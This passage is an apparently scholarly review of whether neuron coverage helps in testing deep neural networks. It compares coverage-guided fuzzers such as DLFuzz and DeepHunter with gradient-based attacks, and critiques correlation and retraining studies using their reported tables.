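DLFuzz replaces random mutation with a gradient. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, change the image so as to increase

$$\mathrm{obj} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j,$$

where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, the c_i are its confidences in the k next most likely classes, and the n_j are the activations of m chosen neurons. The tool keeps a mutant if it raises neuron coverage enough and stays very close to the original. Any change of prediction counts as an error, so DLFuzz needs neither labels nor the other networks that DeepXplore compares. It is a gradient-based attack with a coverage term and a corpus.

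Guo and colleagues report that DLFuzz generated 339% more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore on average, with perturbations 90% smaller. Part of the 339% increase comes from counting several failures per image. On one digit-recognition network, DeepXplore found 20 failures from 20 images and DLFuzz found 47. They also tried four rules for choosing which neurons to activate. Choosing the neurons that earlier tests had activated most often worked about as well as choosing those activated least often, which is odd if the benefit comes from reaching unexplored parts of the network. They report no run without the term that rewards neuron activation.

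### Fuzzing compared with a gradient-based attack

| | Fuzzing with random mutation | Gradient-based attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the network | outputs and some activations | a gradient of the loss with respect to the input |
| Signal | whether the activations are new | which direction makes the answer worse |
| Changes | anything a mutator can produce, such as rotation, fog or edited text | usually small changes to pixels within a fixed budget |
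| Typical failures | visibly altered images, numerical errors, unwanted text | an image that looks like the original but gets a wrong label |

For small changes to pixels, the attack has a large advantage. Let g_i be the slope of the loss for pixel i. An attack that moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction raises the loss by about ε Σ|g_i|. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out. They raise the loss about as often as they lower it, typically by

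$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

If all the slopes are equally steep, the attack's step is √n times as effective for n pixel values, which is a factor of 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The factor is smaller when a few slopes are much steeper than the rest.

Gradient-based search loses its advantage when there is no useful gradient. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to becoming a NaN. A tester who already suspected the logarithm in the loss function could push a probability towards zero, but a fuzzer can find the fault without anyone suspecting it first.

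Fuzzing also finds failures outside the usual perturbation limits of adversarial attacks. In one of Vekariya and colleagues' examples, an automatic contrast adjustment made a network read a house number's 6 as a 5, though a person could still read the digit clearly. Many such failures can be found with only a list of realistic transformations and an oracle, so finding them doesn't show that coverage helped.

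### Retraining a person detector with and without coverage

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested the coverage requirement separately. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds, using 10,000 images for training and another 5,000 for finding errors. An altered image counted as an error if the detector's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or 30% in other runs. For some models, the altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original, measured by neuron coverage, NBC, SNAC, or NBC and SNAC together.

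They then added the errors to the detector's training data and retrained it. One group of models used natural changes such as brightness, sharpness and cropping, and the other used adversarial examples. The table gives the average improvement over the original detector, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Errors used for retraining | Test images | With coverage requirement (8 models) | Without (2 models) |
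| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural changes | unaltered | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| | adversarial | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| | corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial examples | unaltered | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| | adversarial | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| | corrupted | 35.9 | 36.4 |

The models without the coverage requirement did better in five of six comparisons, but this is weak evidence that coverage does harm. The two naturally retrained models without it improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, a wider gap than any between the averages. The models with the requirement also probably had less new training data, because the requirement can only remove images from a given set of errors.

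Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared each mutant's coverage with that of its own original rather than with that of everything tested so far. Their coverage requirement therefore filtered errors but, unlike TensorFuzz's, didn't steer the search towards unexplored behaviour. They also didn't retrain a model on unaltered images from the held-back set, so some of the improvement may come from having more photographs.

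Vekariya and colleagues used seven coverage criteria to steer the search, and the choice of criterion hardly affected how much retraining helped. On all four datasets, a search for high neuron coverage found failures that covered fewer neurons than those found by a search that kept a mutant whenever its activations moved further from the centre of its class. The search for high KMNC also reached lower KMNC than this second search, possibly because the second search favours ever larger changes. All 84 configurations used coverage feedback, so we can't tell from the study what the feedback added.

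### Coverage feedback against random selection

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*. They tested neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises objects or symbols and a program reasons about them. In the arithmetic task, for example, the network reads handwritten digits and operators and the program calculates the result.

All the methods used the same mutations, which left the right answer unchanged. They differed only in which eight mutants they kept as parents for the next round. Random selection also used its own mutants as parents. Each method tried 256 mutants for each of 20 correctly answered inputs, and Wen and colleagues repeated this ten times. The table shows the percentage of mutants that produced a wrong answer.

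| Task | System | Random | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DLFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about shapes | ISED | 1.13 | 0.18 | 1.91 | 1.31 |
| | DOLPHIN | 2.11 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Sudoku from images | ISED | 6.65 | 4.69 | 5.72 | 5.14 |
| | DOLPHIN | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NASR | 9.60 | 9.96 | 9.08 | 10.31 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | ISED | 0.62 | 3.30 | 7.23 | 8.12 |
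| | DOLPHIN | 2.58 | 3.67 | 9.30 | 10.20 |
| | NASR | 3.27 | 4.77 | 14.88 | 10.00 |
| Navigation commands | NeSyCoCo | 1.07 | 0.74 | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Mean | | 3.16 | 3.18 | 6.06 | 5.61 |

DeepHunter did worse than random selection in five of the nine rows, TensorFuzz in four and DLFuzz in three. The higher averages for TensorFuzz and DLFuzz come mostly from handwritten arithmetic, where all three fuzzers beat random selection on every system. Without that task, the averages are 3.7% for random selection, 2.8% for DeepHunter, 3.9% for TensorFuzz and 3.7% for DLFuzz.

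Wen and colleagues adapted only the feedback from each tool, running DeepHunter without its own mutations and DLFuzz without its gradient, so these results don't test the original tools. They also compared the fuzzers with their own method, which reached 16.2%, and they give no error bars for these rates. The row for Sudoku with DOLPHIN looks suspicious, because each fuzzer tried 51,200 mutants without a failure, while random selection would have found about 700. Chance can't explain that difference, so either the feedback steered the search away from errors or something went wrong in the adaptation.

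Wen and colleagues also ran their method with one signal at a time. When it kept the mutants whose activations differed most from those in an archive, much as TensorFuzz does, an average of 6.6% of mutants failed. When it kept the mutants for which a wrong answer came closest to outscoring the right one, 15.1% failed. The second signal measures much the same thing as an attack's loss, though the search used no gradient.

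## Correlation studies: does higher coverage predict robustness?

Fuzzing experiments measure whether coverage is useful as feedback during a search. Other researchers have measured coverage and robustness separately and calculated how closely the two are correlated. In such studies, the idea that high coverage predicts robustness can mean three things:

- Fault finding: of two test suites for the same network, the one with higher coverage exposes more errors.
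- Comparing networks: of two networks that run the same test suite, the one with higher coverage is more robust.
- Retraining: adding tests that raise coverage to a network's training data makes it more robust than adding tests that don't.

In ordinary software, testers care mostly about finding faults. If the same tests reach a larger share of one program's lines than another's, that doesn't make the first program safer, since it may just have fewer lines. Retraining a network corresponds to fixing a bug, but it can change every weight, while a programmer changes only a few lines.

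Even for ordinary software, researchers disagree about how well code coverage predicts fault finding. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was inspired by *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014).

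### Test suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues studied fault finding while holding test suite size fixed. They used six image classifiers, two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs at random, so the adversarial share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

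They then ranked the suites by coverage and by adversarial share and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if there is no steady trend. Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate up to 0.7, and strong above 0.7.

The table shows four of their seven criteria: neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.5, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) and likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC). For the classifiers, it shows only the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). The last column gives LSC's correlation with the share of inputs the network got wrong, in suites without adversarial inputs.

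| Network | Adversarial inputs | NC | KMNC | SNAC | LSC | LSC, ordinary inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | CW | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CW | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | CW | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | CW | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | CW | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
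| ResNet-50, ImageNet | CW | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Dave, driving | blocked patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Dave, driving | changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Chauffeur, driving | blocked patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chauffeur, driving | changed lighting | −0.06 | −0.99 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| DeepSpeech, speech | audio attack | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

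The structural criteria performed poorly. Of the 29 combinations of network and attack, KMNC had a moderate positive correlation in one and a negative correlation in 13. Test suite size largely explains the conflict with Ma and colleagues' results, because the adversarial examples that raised KMNC in their study also doubled the suite.

SNAC was the best of the structural criteria, with a moderate or stronger correlation in five of the 29 combinations. But on ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for examples from the one-step attack FGSM and only 0.14 for CW examples. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM doesn't minimize its changes, so it more easily pushes neurons beyond their training range. On Dave, the correlation was positive for blocked patches but negative for changed lighting.

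A correlation near zero doesn't prove that adversarial inputs have no effect on coverage. Suppose ordinary inputs cover one half of the neurons and adversarial inputs cover the other half. An even mixture then scores 100%, while either kind alone scores 50%. As the adversarial share grows, coverage rises and then falls, so Spearman's correlation, which detects only a consistent rise or fall, is near zero. A tester who ranked these suites by coverage would still get the wrong order, because the all-adversarial suite has the most errors but scores only 50%.

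Some of the figures also need checking. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the results for the CW and BIM attacks agree to within 0.01 on all seven criteria. Separately drawn test suites should differ by more than that through chance alone, so the two sets of results may share data.

### The case for surprise coverage

LSC had the best results of any criterion in these experiments, with at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine networks. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing a network's behaviour on the tests with its behaviour on the training data is more promising than counting covered neurons.

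But these correlations depend heavily on the upper bound U, above which an input counts as too surprising to be relevant. Chen and colleagues set U to the highest score of any test input, which excluded nothing. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth, LSC's correlation for CW examples fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Presumably most of the excluded inputs were adversarial, so a suite with more adversarial inputs had fewer inputs left to fill its buckets. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on how to set U for a new network.

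LSC also lost its advantage on suites of ordinary inputs. Across all criteria and networks, 45 of the 61 correlations between coverage and the share of errors were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. The highest was 0.20, for KMNC on the speech recogniser.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in ordinary data, which leaves nearly every suite with the same share of errors. This explanation is reasonable for LeNet-5, which misclassifies 1.3% of digits, so a suite of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take four. It is less convincing for the two ImageNet networks, which misclassify about a third of the images. Their number of errors typically varies by 15 from one suite to the next, yet the highest correlation on either network was 0.19.

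Adversarial examples are poor evidence that a coverage criterion finds faults. In the mixed suites, adversarial examples changed the coverage and also accounted for most of the errors, so any criterion that responds to altered inputs appeared to detect faults. The strong correlations disappear in suites of ordinary inputs, where this connection is absent.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds evidence from 210 configurations, which combine six network-dataset pairs, seven coverage criteria and five suite sizes. The criteria included neuron coverage, the *DeepGauge* criteria and both kinds of surprise coverage. The paper concludes that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

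### Why more coverage may not mean more errors

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) offers an explanation. In Dong and colleagues' summary, adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up. Yan and colleagues report the paper's main conclusion, that earlier tools probably found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

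Every coverage criterion sorts inputs into groups and treats the inputs in each group as equivalent. In ordinary software, testing one input per group makes sense because inputs that follow the same path through a program tend to succeed or fail together. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that this reasoning fails for networks if adversarial examples are everywhere. In the two-pixel network, inputs with the same activation pattern produced both right and wrong answers. If every group contains errors, a test in a new group is no more likely to fail than another test in an old one.

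Yan and colleagues modified a gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for adversarial examples. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight of their networks. A tester could therefore keep finding errors with little change in coverage.

They also measured how the number of distinct combinations of top neurons grew as they added images. The growth was almost linear, and the original images raised the number about as much as their adversarial versions did. This criterion therefore measures little more than the number of images.

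### DeepHunter against PGD

Yan and colleagues compared how well the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter and the PGD attack find faults, generating 1,000 images per network with each. On average, the networks misclassified 84% of DeepHunter's images and 99% of PGD's. PGD caused more misclassifications on seven of the eight networks. The exception was VGG-16, which misclassified 94.4% of DeepHunter's images and 88.7% of PGD's.

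PGD also made smaller changes. On the digit classifiers, the largest change to a pixel was 0.3 for PGD and almost 1, the whole brightness range, for DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, because a slight rotation can turn a black pixel white without changing what the image shows. (For CIFAR-10 they list changes above 3 for DeepHunter, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1, so those figures must use another scale.)

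Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a set of satellite images. They also added FGSM, which requires much less computation than PGD. The gradient-based methods again produced significantly more errors, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there were no real one.)

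Yang and colleagues tested whether DeepHunter was held back by changes such as rotation and blurring, which a gradient-based attack doesn't use. They made two versions of the tool, one that could only change contrast, brightness and individual pixels or add noise, and one that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how many errors they found (p = 0.45).

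These comparisons show that attacks find errors faster than coverage-guided testing, but they don't measure what coverage contributes. Because PGD uses the gradient, it would probably find errors faster than DeepHunter whatever rule DeepHunter used to keep its mutants. Neither study included a random-selection control like the one Wen and colleagues used.

### Two measures of a network's robustness

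Dong and colleagues compared networks with one another, so they needed robustness scores that didn't depend on a particular attack. They used the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

For the Lipschitz constant, they calculated an upper bound one layer at a time. For L∞ distance, the constant of a fully connected layer j is

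$$\alpha_j = \max_k \sum_i |w_{ik}|,$$

where the sum runs over the weights that lead into neuron k. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a bound for a simple network.

In the two-pixel network, both weights into each hidden neuron have an absolute value of 1, so the first layer's constant is 2. A's lead over B is 3·h2 − h1 − h3, so the second layer's constant is 5 and the bound for the whole network is 2 × 5 = 10. The true constant is 6. The bound is too high because multiplying the constants assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as possible at the same time. It usually gets looser as layers are added, so it is a poor way to compare networks of very different depths.

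The CLEVER score (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) applies to one input at a time. It estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. For an input x that the network puts in class c, it is roughly

$$\mathrm{CLEVER}(x) \approx \min_{i \neq c} \frac{Z_c(x) - Z_i(x)}{\hat L_i(x)},$$

where the numerator is the lead of c over class i and the denominator is an estimate of how steeply that lead can fall near x. To get the estimate, the method samples many points around x, calculates the slope at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the steepest slope. For the two-pixel input (0.6, 0.4), the score would be about 0.017, the same distance that the Lipschitz bound gave earlier.

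A higher CLEVER score or a lower Lipschitz constant indicates a more robust network. The CLEVER score does not prove robustness, because the network may have a steeper spot that the samples miss. It also takes a lot of computation. Dong and colleagues needed 12 hours on a graphics processor to score one 22-layer GoogLeNet.

### One hundred networks on the same tests

Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families. They attacked each network with FGSM, CW and JSMA and retrained a separate copy on the examples from each attack, which brought the total to 100. They measured eight coverage criteria for every network, using the original test images from its dataset. The study took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

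They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score. Ignoring ties, this means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in 58% to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.

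On MNIST, no other criterion correlated significantly with either measure. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, top-k neuron coverage and likelihood-based surprise were also negatively correlated with the CLEVER score, while SNAC had a weak positive correlation.

The negative correlations are too weak to show that high neuron coverage predicts lower robustness. Dong and colleagues tested dozens of correlations, and about one in twenty would appear significant by chance. The 100 networks are also not independent, since 75 of them are retrained copies of the other 25. Even if they were independent, a correlation among the 56 MNIST networks would need a magnitude of about 0.18 to be significant, so the weaker correlations in the range are doubtful.

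Differences between the families are a further problem because they can reverse the correlation found within each family. Suppose two VGG networks have coverage of 80% and 82% and CLEVER scores of 0.3 and 0.4, while two ResNets have coverage of 95% and 97% and scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The network with higher coverage is more robust within each family but less robust in all four pairs that mix families, so Kendall's correlation across all four networks is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

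These numbers are invented, but coverage does differ by network family. All the ResNets that Li, Mao and colleagues tested had higher neuron coverage than the VGG networks they tested, at both thresholds shown earlier. Dong and colleagues found that correlations for the GoogLeNet networks were often opposite to those for the LeNet and VGG families, though mainly for measures other than coverage.

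Pooling data from different networks may also explain a strange result in Yan and colleagues' study, a correlation of −0.35 between neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.9. They describe adding inputs to a suite step by step. Neither score can fall as inputs are added, so the correlation on a single network could not be negative. The figure presumably combines several networks, some with high scores at one threshold and low scores at the other.

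Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on every network, so their correlations between coverage and robustness apply only to comparing networks. The correlations are a good reason for a tester not to choose between two networks by their coverage, but they don't show whether a test suite with higher coverage would find more errors in either one.

### Retraining without a coverage control

Dong and colleagues also compared each retrained network with its original. They measured how much the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant had changed, and how much the adversarial examples had increased the test suite's coverage. A larger gain in coverage wasn't associated with a larger gain in robustness for any criterion. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

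These examples came from attacks and weren't chosen for their coverage, so this is only an indirect test of retraining on high-coverage inputs. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues also accepted original networks with accuracy above 80% but required more than 85% after retraining. Some of the change in robustness may therefore come from better training in general.

Yan and colleagues started with the original training data and repeatedly added the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most. After ten rounds they had 11 training sets, including the original, each with coverage at least as high as the one before. They trained a network on each set, attacked it, and calculated 11 measures of the attack, such as its success rate and the size of the changes it needed. None of the measures improved steadily from one network to the next. Across all the networks and datasets, no correlation between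 a coverage criterion and one of these measures exceeded 0.4 in absolute value.

Steady improvement is a strict requirement, because training a network twice on the same data can produce noticeably different results. The added images also made up only 3% to 5% of the training data, perhaps too little to affect robustness much. Each new set had more adversarial images as well as higher coverage, so even a clear improvement could have come from the extra images rather than the coverage.

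In another experiment, Yan and colleagues compared retraining on coverage-guided tests with adversarial training, which generates PGD attacks throughout training and trains the network to classify them correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original network, in percentage points. SADL-1 to SADL-3 are classifiers for photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Coverage-guided retraining: unaltered images | coverage-guided tests | PGD | PGD training: unaltered images | coverage-guided tests | PGD |
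| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | +0.1 | +2.4 | 0 | −1.1 | +3.4 | +19.2 |
| LeNet-4 | +0.1 | +2.3 | 0 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +9.6 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | 0 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +30.3 |
| VGG-16 | −82.8 | −47.4 | +8.8 | −5.0 | −1.4 | +39.7 |
| ResNet-20 | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| SADL-1 | +4.3 | +6.9 | 0 | −3.9 | −4.8 | +46.6 |
| SADL-2 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +0.1 | −6.1 | −4.8 | +44.6 |
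| SADL-3 | +1.7 | +5.1 | +1.1 | −4.9 | −5.2 | +50.6 |

Coverage-guided retraining improved accuracy on coverage-guided tests for seven of the eight networks, and it made all three house-number classifiers more accurate on unaltered photographs. PGD training made those three classifiers less accurate on both the tests and the photographs. But coverage-guided retraining gave almost no protection against PGD. VGG-16's gain of 8.8 points is not evidence of robustness, because retraining had reduced its accuracy to 10% on ten classes, which is no better than guessing.

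Each method therefore helped mainly against its own kind of change. Reports that coverage-guided retraining works can be compatible with findings that it doesn't make a network robust to gradient-based attacks. The gains can't be credited to coverage, because Yan and colleagues didn't retrain a network on DeepHunter's mutations without coverage feedback.

The coverage-guided tests in this table also can't be the same as those in the earlier comparison with PGD, because the original LeNet-1 classified about 88% of these tests correctly but only 7.5% of DeepHunter's images in that comparison.

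### Errors that raise coverage and errors that don't

Yang and colleagues designed the most direct test of retraining. They split the training data into parts and mutated the images in one part with DeepHunter's transformations. They kept the mutated images that the network misclassified and that raised its neuron coverage, added these to the dataset, and retrained the network. They then repeated the process on the next part with the retrained network. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with misclassified images that did not raise coverage. Both groups were errors produced by the same mutations, so this comparison isolates the effect of coverage much better than one between DeepHunter and PGD.

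The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. It apparently made little difference whether an image that exposed an error also activated a new neuron.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Several of the p-values are identical, which often happens when a rank-based test compares only a few values, and such a test can easily miss a real difference. The printed procedure also has no step to equalize the group sizes. Most mutated images probably don't activate a new neuron once the whole training set has been counted, so the group that raised coverage may have been smaller.

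Yang and colleagues also confirmed that training against gradient-based attacks doesn't repair the errors DeepHunter finds. It lowered the networks' accuracy on DeepHunter's tests (p = 0.024). Adversarial training helped no more when DeepHunter changed only contrast, brightness, pixels and noise. This counts against Yan and colleagues' suspicion that the training failed because PGD can't imitate rotation and blurring.

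Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different defects even when they use the same kind of transformation. This is a reason to test with both, though the difference may come from the size of the changes. Their attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, while a change of brightness or contrast can easily exceed these limits. Giving both methods the same limit per pixel would show whether they still find different defects.

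## Adding neuron coverage to adversarial attacks

Correlation studies don't show what happens when a tester deliberately raises coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this by modifying two standard attacks, PGD and CW. They added a term that rewards even activations and raised its weight from zero in steps. Pei and colleagues had already found that DeepXplore's coverage term reduced the number of disagreements, but they had compared only two weights.

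### The diversity term

The modified CW attack looks for the change δ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \alpha\, L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first two parts are the ordinary attack on the network h, with α and L replacing the earlier c and f. In the new part, out_l is the list of activations in layer l and U is the uniform distribution. The function div is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active and grows as a few of them dominate. PGD maximises its loss, so it subtracts the divergence term.

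More even activations raise neuron coverage because the score rescales each layer. Pulling a layer's activations towards their average brings the weak neurons closer to the strongest, which lifts some over the threshold. Harel-Canada (2019), in a master's thesis with the same title, explains why the attack doesn't use neuron coverage itself. Computing it took 1 to 94 seconds depending on the network, which is too slow for an attack that needs thousands of steps. Coverage also jumps whenever a neuron crosses the threshold, so it gives the attack no useful gradient to follow.

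The two-pixel network from the start shows the term at work. One simple way to compare a layer with the uniform distribution is to divide each activation by the layer's total, which gives every neuron a share p_i. With three hidden neurons, the divergence is then

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln(3 p_i).$$

| Input | h1, h2, h3 | D | h2 as a fraction of h1 | A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
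| (0.58, 0.42), PGD's adversarial example | 0.5, 0.16, 0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.4), the original | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| (0.62, 0.38), the harmless image | 0.5, 0.24, 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The diversity term favors the last row, where the activations are most even. If the coverage threshold were 0.45, only that image would cover h2, so the term would raise coverage in this case. Like DeepXplore's coverage term, it gets no gradient from an inactive neuron such as h3.

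### Why the attack gets weaker

In this example, the two goals require exactly opposite changes to the pixels. Suppose the attacker minimises A's lead plus λ times D, with a budget of 0.02 per pixel. At λ = 1, the best allowed point is still PGD's corner, where the network gives the wrong answer. At λ = 10, the best point is the opposite corner, where the network is more confident in the right answer than it was before the attack.

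Inputs to real networks have far more pixels, but each pixel still has a single value and a limited budget. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so when the gradients of the loss and the diversity term have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel moves. As λ grows, that is more often the diversity term's gradient. If the two gradients were unrelated and λ were enormous, about half the pixels would move the wrong way for the attack, which would then do little better than random noise. CW has no fixed budget, but with a large λ the diversity term outweighs both the reward for a wrong answer and the penalty on the size of the change.

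The averages that Harel-Canada and colleagues report fit this account.

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The largest single drop in success rate comes when the term is first added. Even without the term, the success rate is surprisingly low. PGD alone fooled Yan and colleagues' undefended classifiers 99% of the time, so some of these attacks must have been weak to begin with. The term doesn't always reduce the success rate. About 23% of all the test suites had a success rate of 100%.

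This is the firmest result in the study because the experimenters set λ themselves. But almost any extra goal would compete with the attack. A term that rewarded a blue tint, for example, would also use up part of each pixel's budget, and the lower success rate wouldn't show that blue images are bad tests. A control with an irrelevant term of similar strength would have shown how much of the drop in success is specific to coverage. The paper also doesn't list the coverage reached at each weight, so we can't tell how much coverage increased for each point of success lost.

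### Eight networks and 2,095 test suites

The experiment covered four digit classifiers with 478 to 35,410 neurons, two CIFAR-10 classifiers (ResNet56 and DenseNet121) with more than half a million each, and two driving networks with 82,669 each. Each test suite began as 100 images, split equally among the classes, and the attack altered all of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied λ, the layer the coverage term acted on, the PGD budget ε (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3) and CW's confidence setting, which produced 2,095 suites. All the attacks were untargeted so that the coverage term could shift predictions towards any class.

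They measured three outcomes for every suite:

- Defects found: the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the driving networks, they cut the range of steering angles into 25 intervals of 2° and counted a different interval as an error.
- Naturalness: two scores borrowed from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier, InceptionV3, assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set spans many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that InceptionV3 extracts from the altered images with those from the originals, so a lower value means more natural images. The digit networks don't take part, because neither score suits digits on a blank background.
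- Output impartiality, or evenness: how equally the network's predictions spread over the classes.

The evenness measure comes from ecology, where Pielou's index describes how equally individuals are distributed over species. If P_k is the share of predictions that fall in class k and there are |C| classes, it is

$$E = \frac{-\sum_k P_k \log P_k}{\log |C|}.$$

It equals 1 when every class gets the same number of predictions and 0 when all the predictions fall in one class.

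The table gives the results at a coverage threshold of 0.2. The coverage column gives the coverage of the original images, then the average after the attack, calculated from the reported relative increases. The other columns show the correlation between coverage and each outcome, first for CW and then for PGD. A dash means either that the measure doesn't apply or that the paper reports no value, presumably because the outcome didn't vary.

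| Network | Neuron coverage | Defects found | FID (lower is better) | Evenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCNet5 | 61.2% → 75.0% | −0.23; −0.52 | – | 0.43; 0.74 |
| FCNet10 | 16.8% → 26.0% | 0.76; −0.16 | – | −0.70; 0.34 |
| Conv1DNet | 12.7% → 13.8% | –; −0.37 | – | 0.08; 0.18 |
| Conv2DNet | 23.9% → 26.1% | −0.20; −0.04 | – | −0.02; 0.11 |
| ResNet56 | 26.9% → 28.0% | 0.59; 0.52 | 0.76; 0.42 | 0.45; 0.07 |
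| DenseNet121 | 12.9% → 13.8% | −0.21; 0.18 | 0.13; −0.06 | 0.11; −0.18 |
| DAVE2 | 13.3% → 13.9% | −0.17; −0.16 | −0.22; 0.97 | –; 0.13 |
| DAVE2-N | 14.7% → 18.6% | –; −0.10 | 0.50; 0.78 | 0.01; 0.19 |

The added term did little to raise coverage on the large networks. ResNet56 and DenseNet121 gained about one percentage point each, and coverage on DAVE2 fell by 16% in relative terms at a threshold of 0.75. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about raising coverage on small digit classifiers.

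Harel-Canada and colleagues required a positive correlation of at least 0.7, which is a demanding standard for coverage. Across all four thresholds, 2 of 64 results met it for defects, 1 of 64 for naturalness and 3 of 64 for evenness. These results are a fair reason to reject the claim that higher coverage reliably means a better suite.

These correlations give much less support to their further claim that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection. They count 33 negative results out of 64, but 23 of those are weaker than −0.3, and some are practically zero. Of the stronger correlations, ten are negative and eight are positive. ResNet56, one of the two largest classifiers, has moderately positive correlations at three of the four thresholds for CW and at two for PGD.

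Each correlation also pools suites that differ in ε and target layer as well as λ. A larger ε lets PGD change the image more, which by itself can raise the success rate, the coverage and the FID. Comparing suites with the same ε and target layer would have avoided this.

### Less natural images

Naturalness suffered more consistently. FID rose with coverage in 24 of 32 results, so the paper's word "invariably" is too strong. In one pair of ResNet56 suites, the suite with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10 and the suite with 33% coverage had an FID of 2.96. The second suite's images look clearly noisier.

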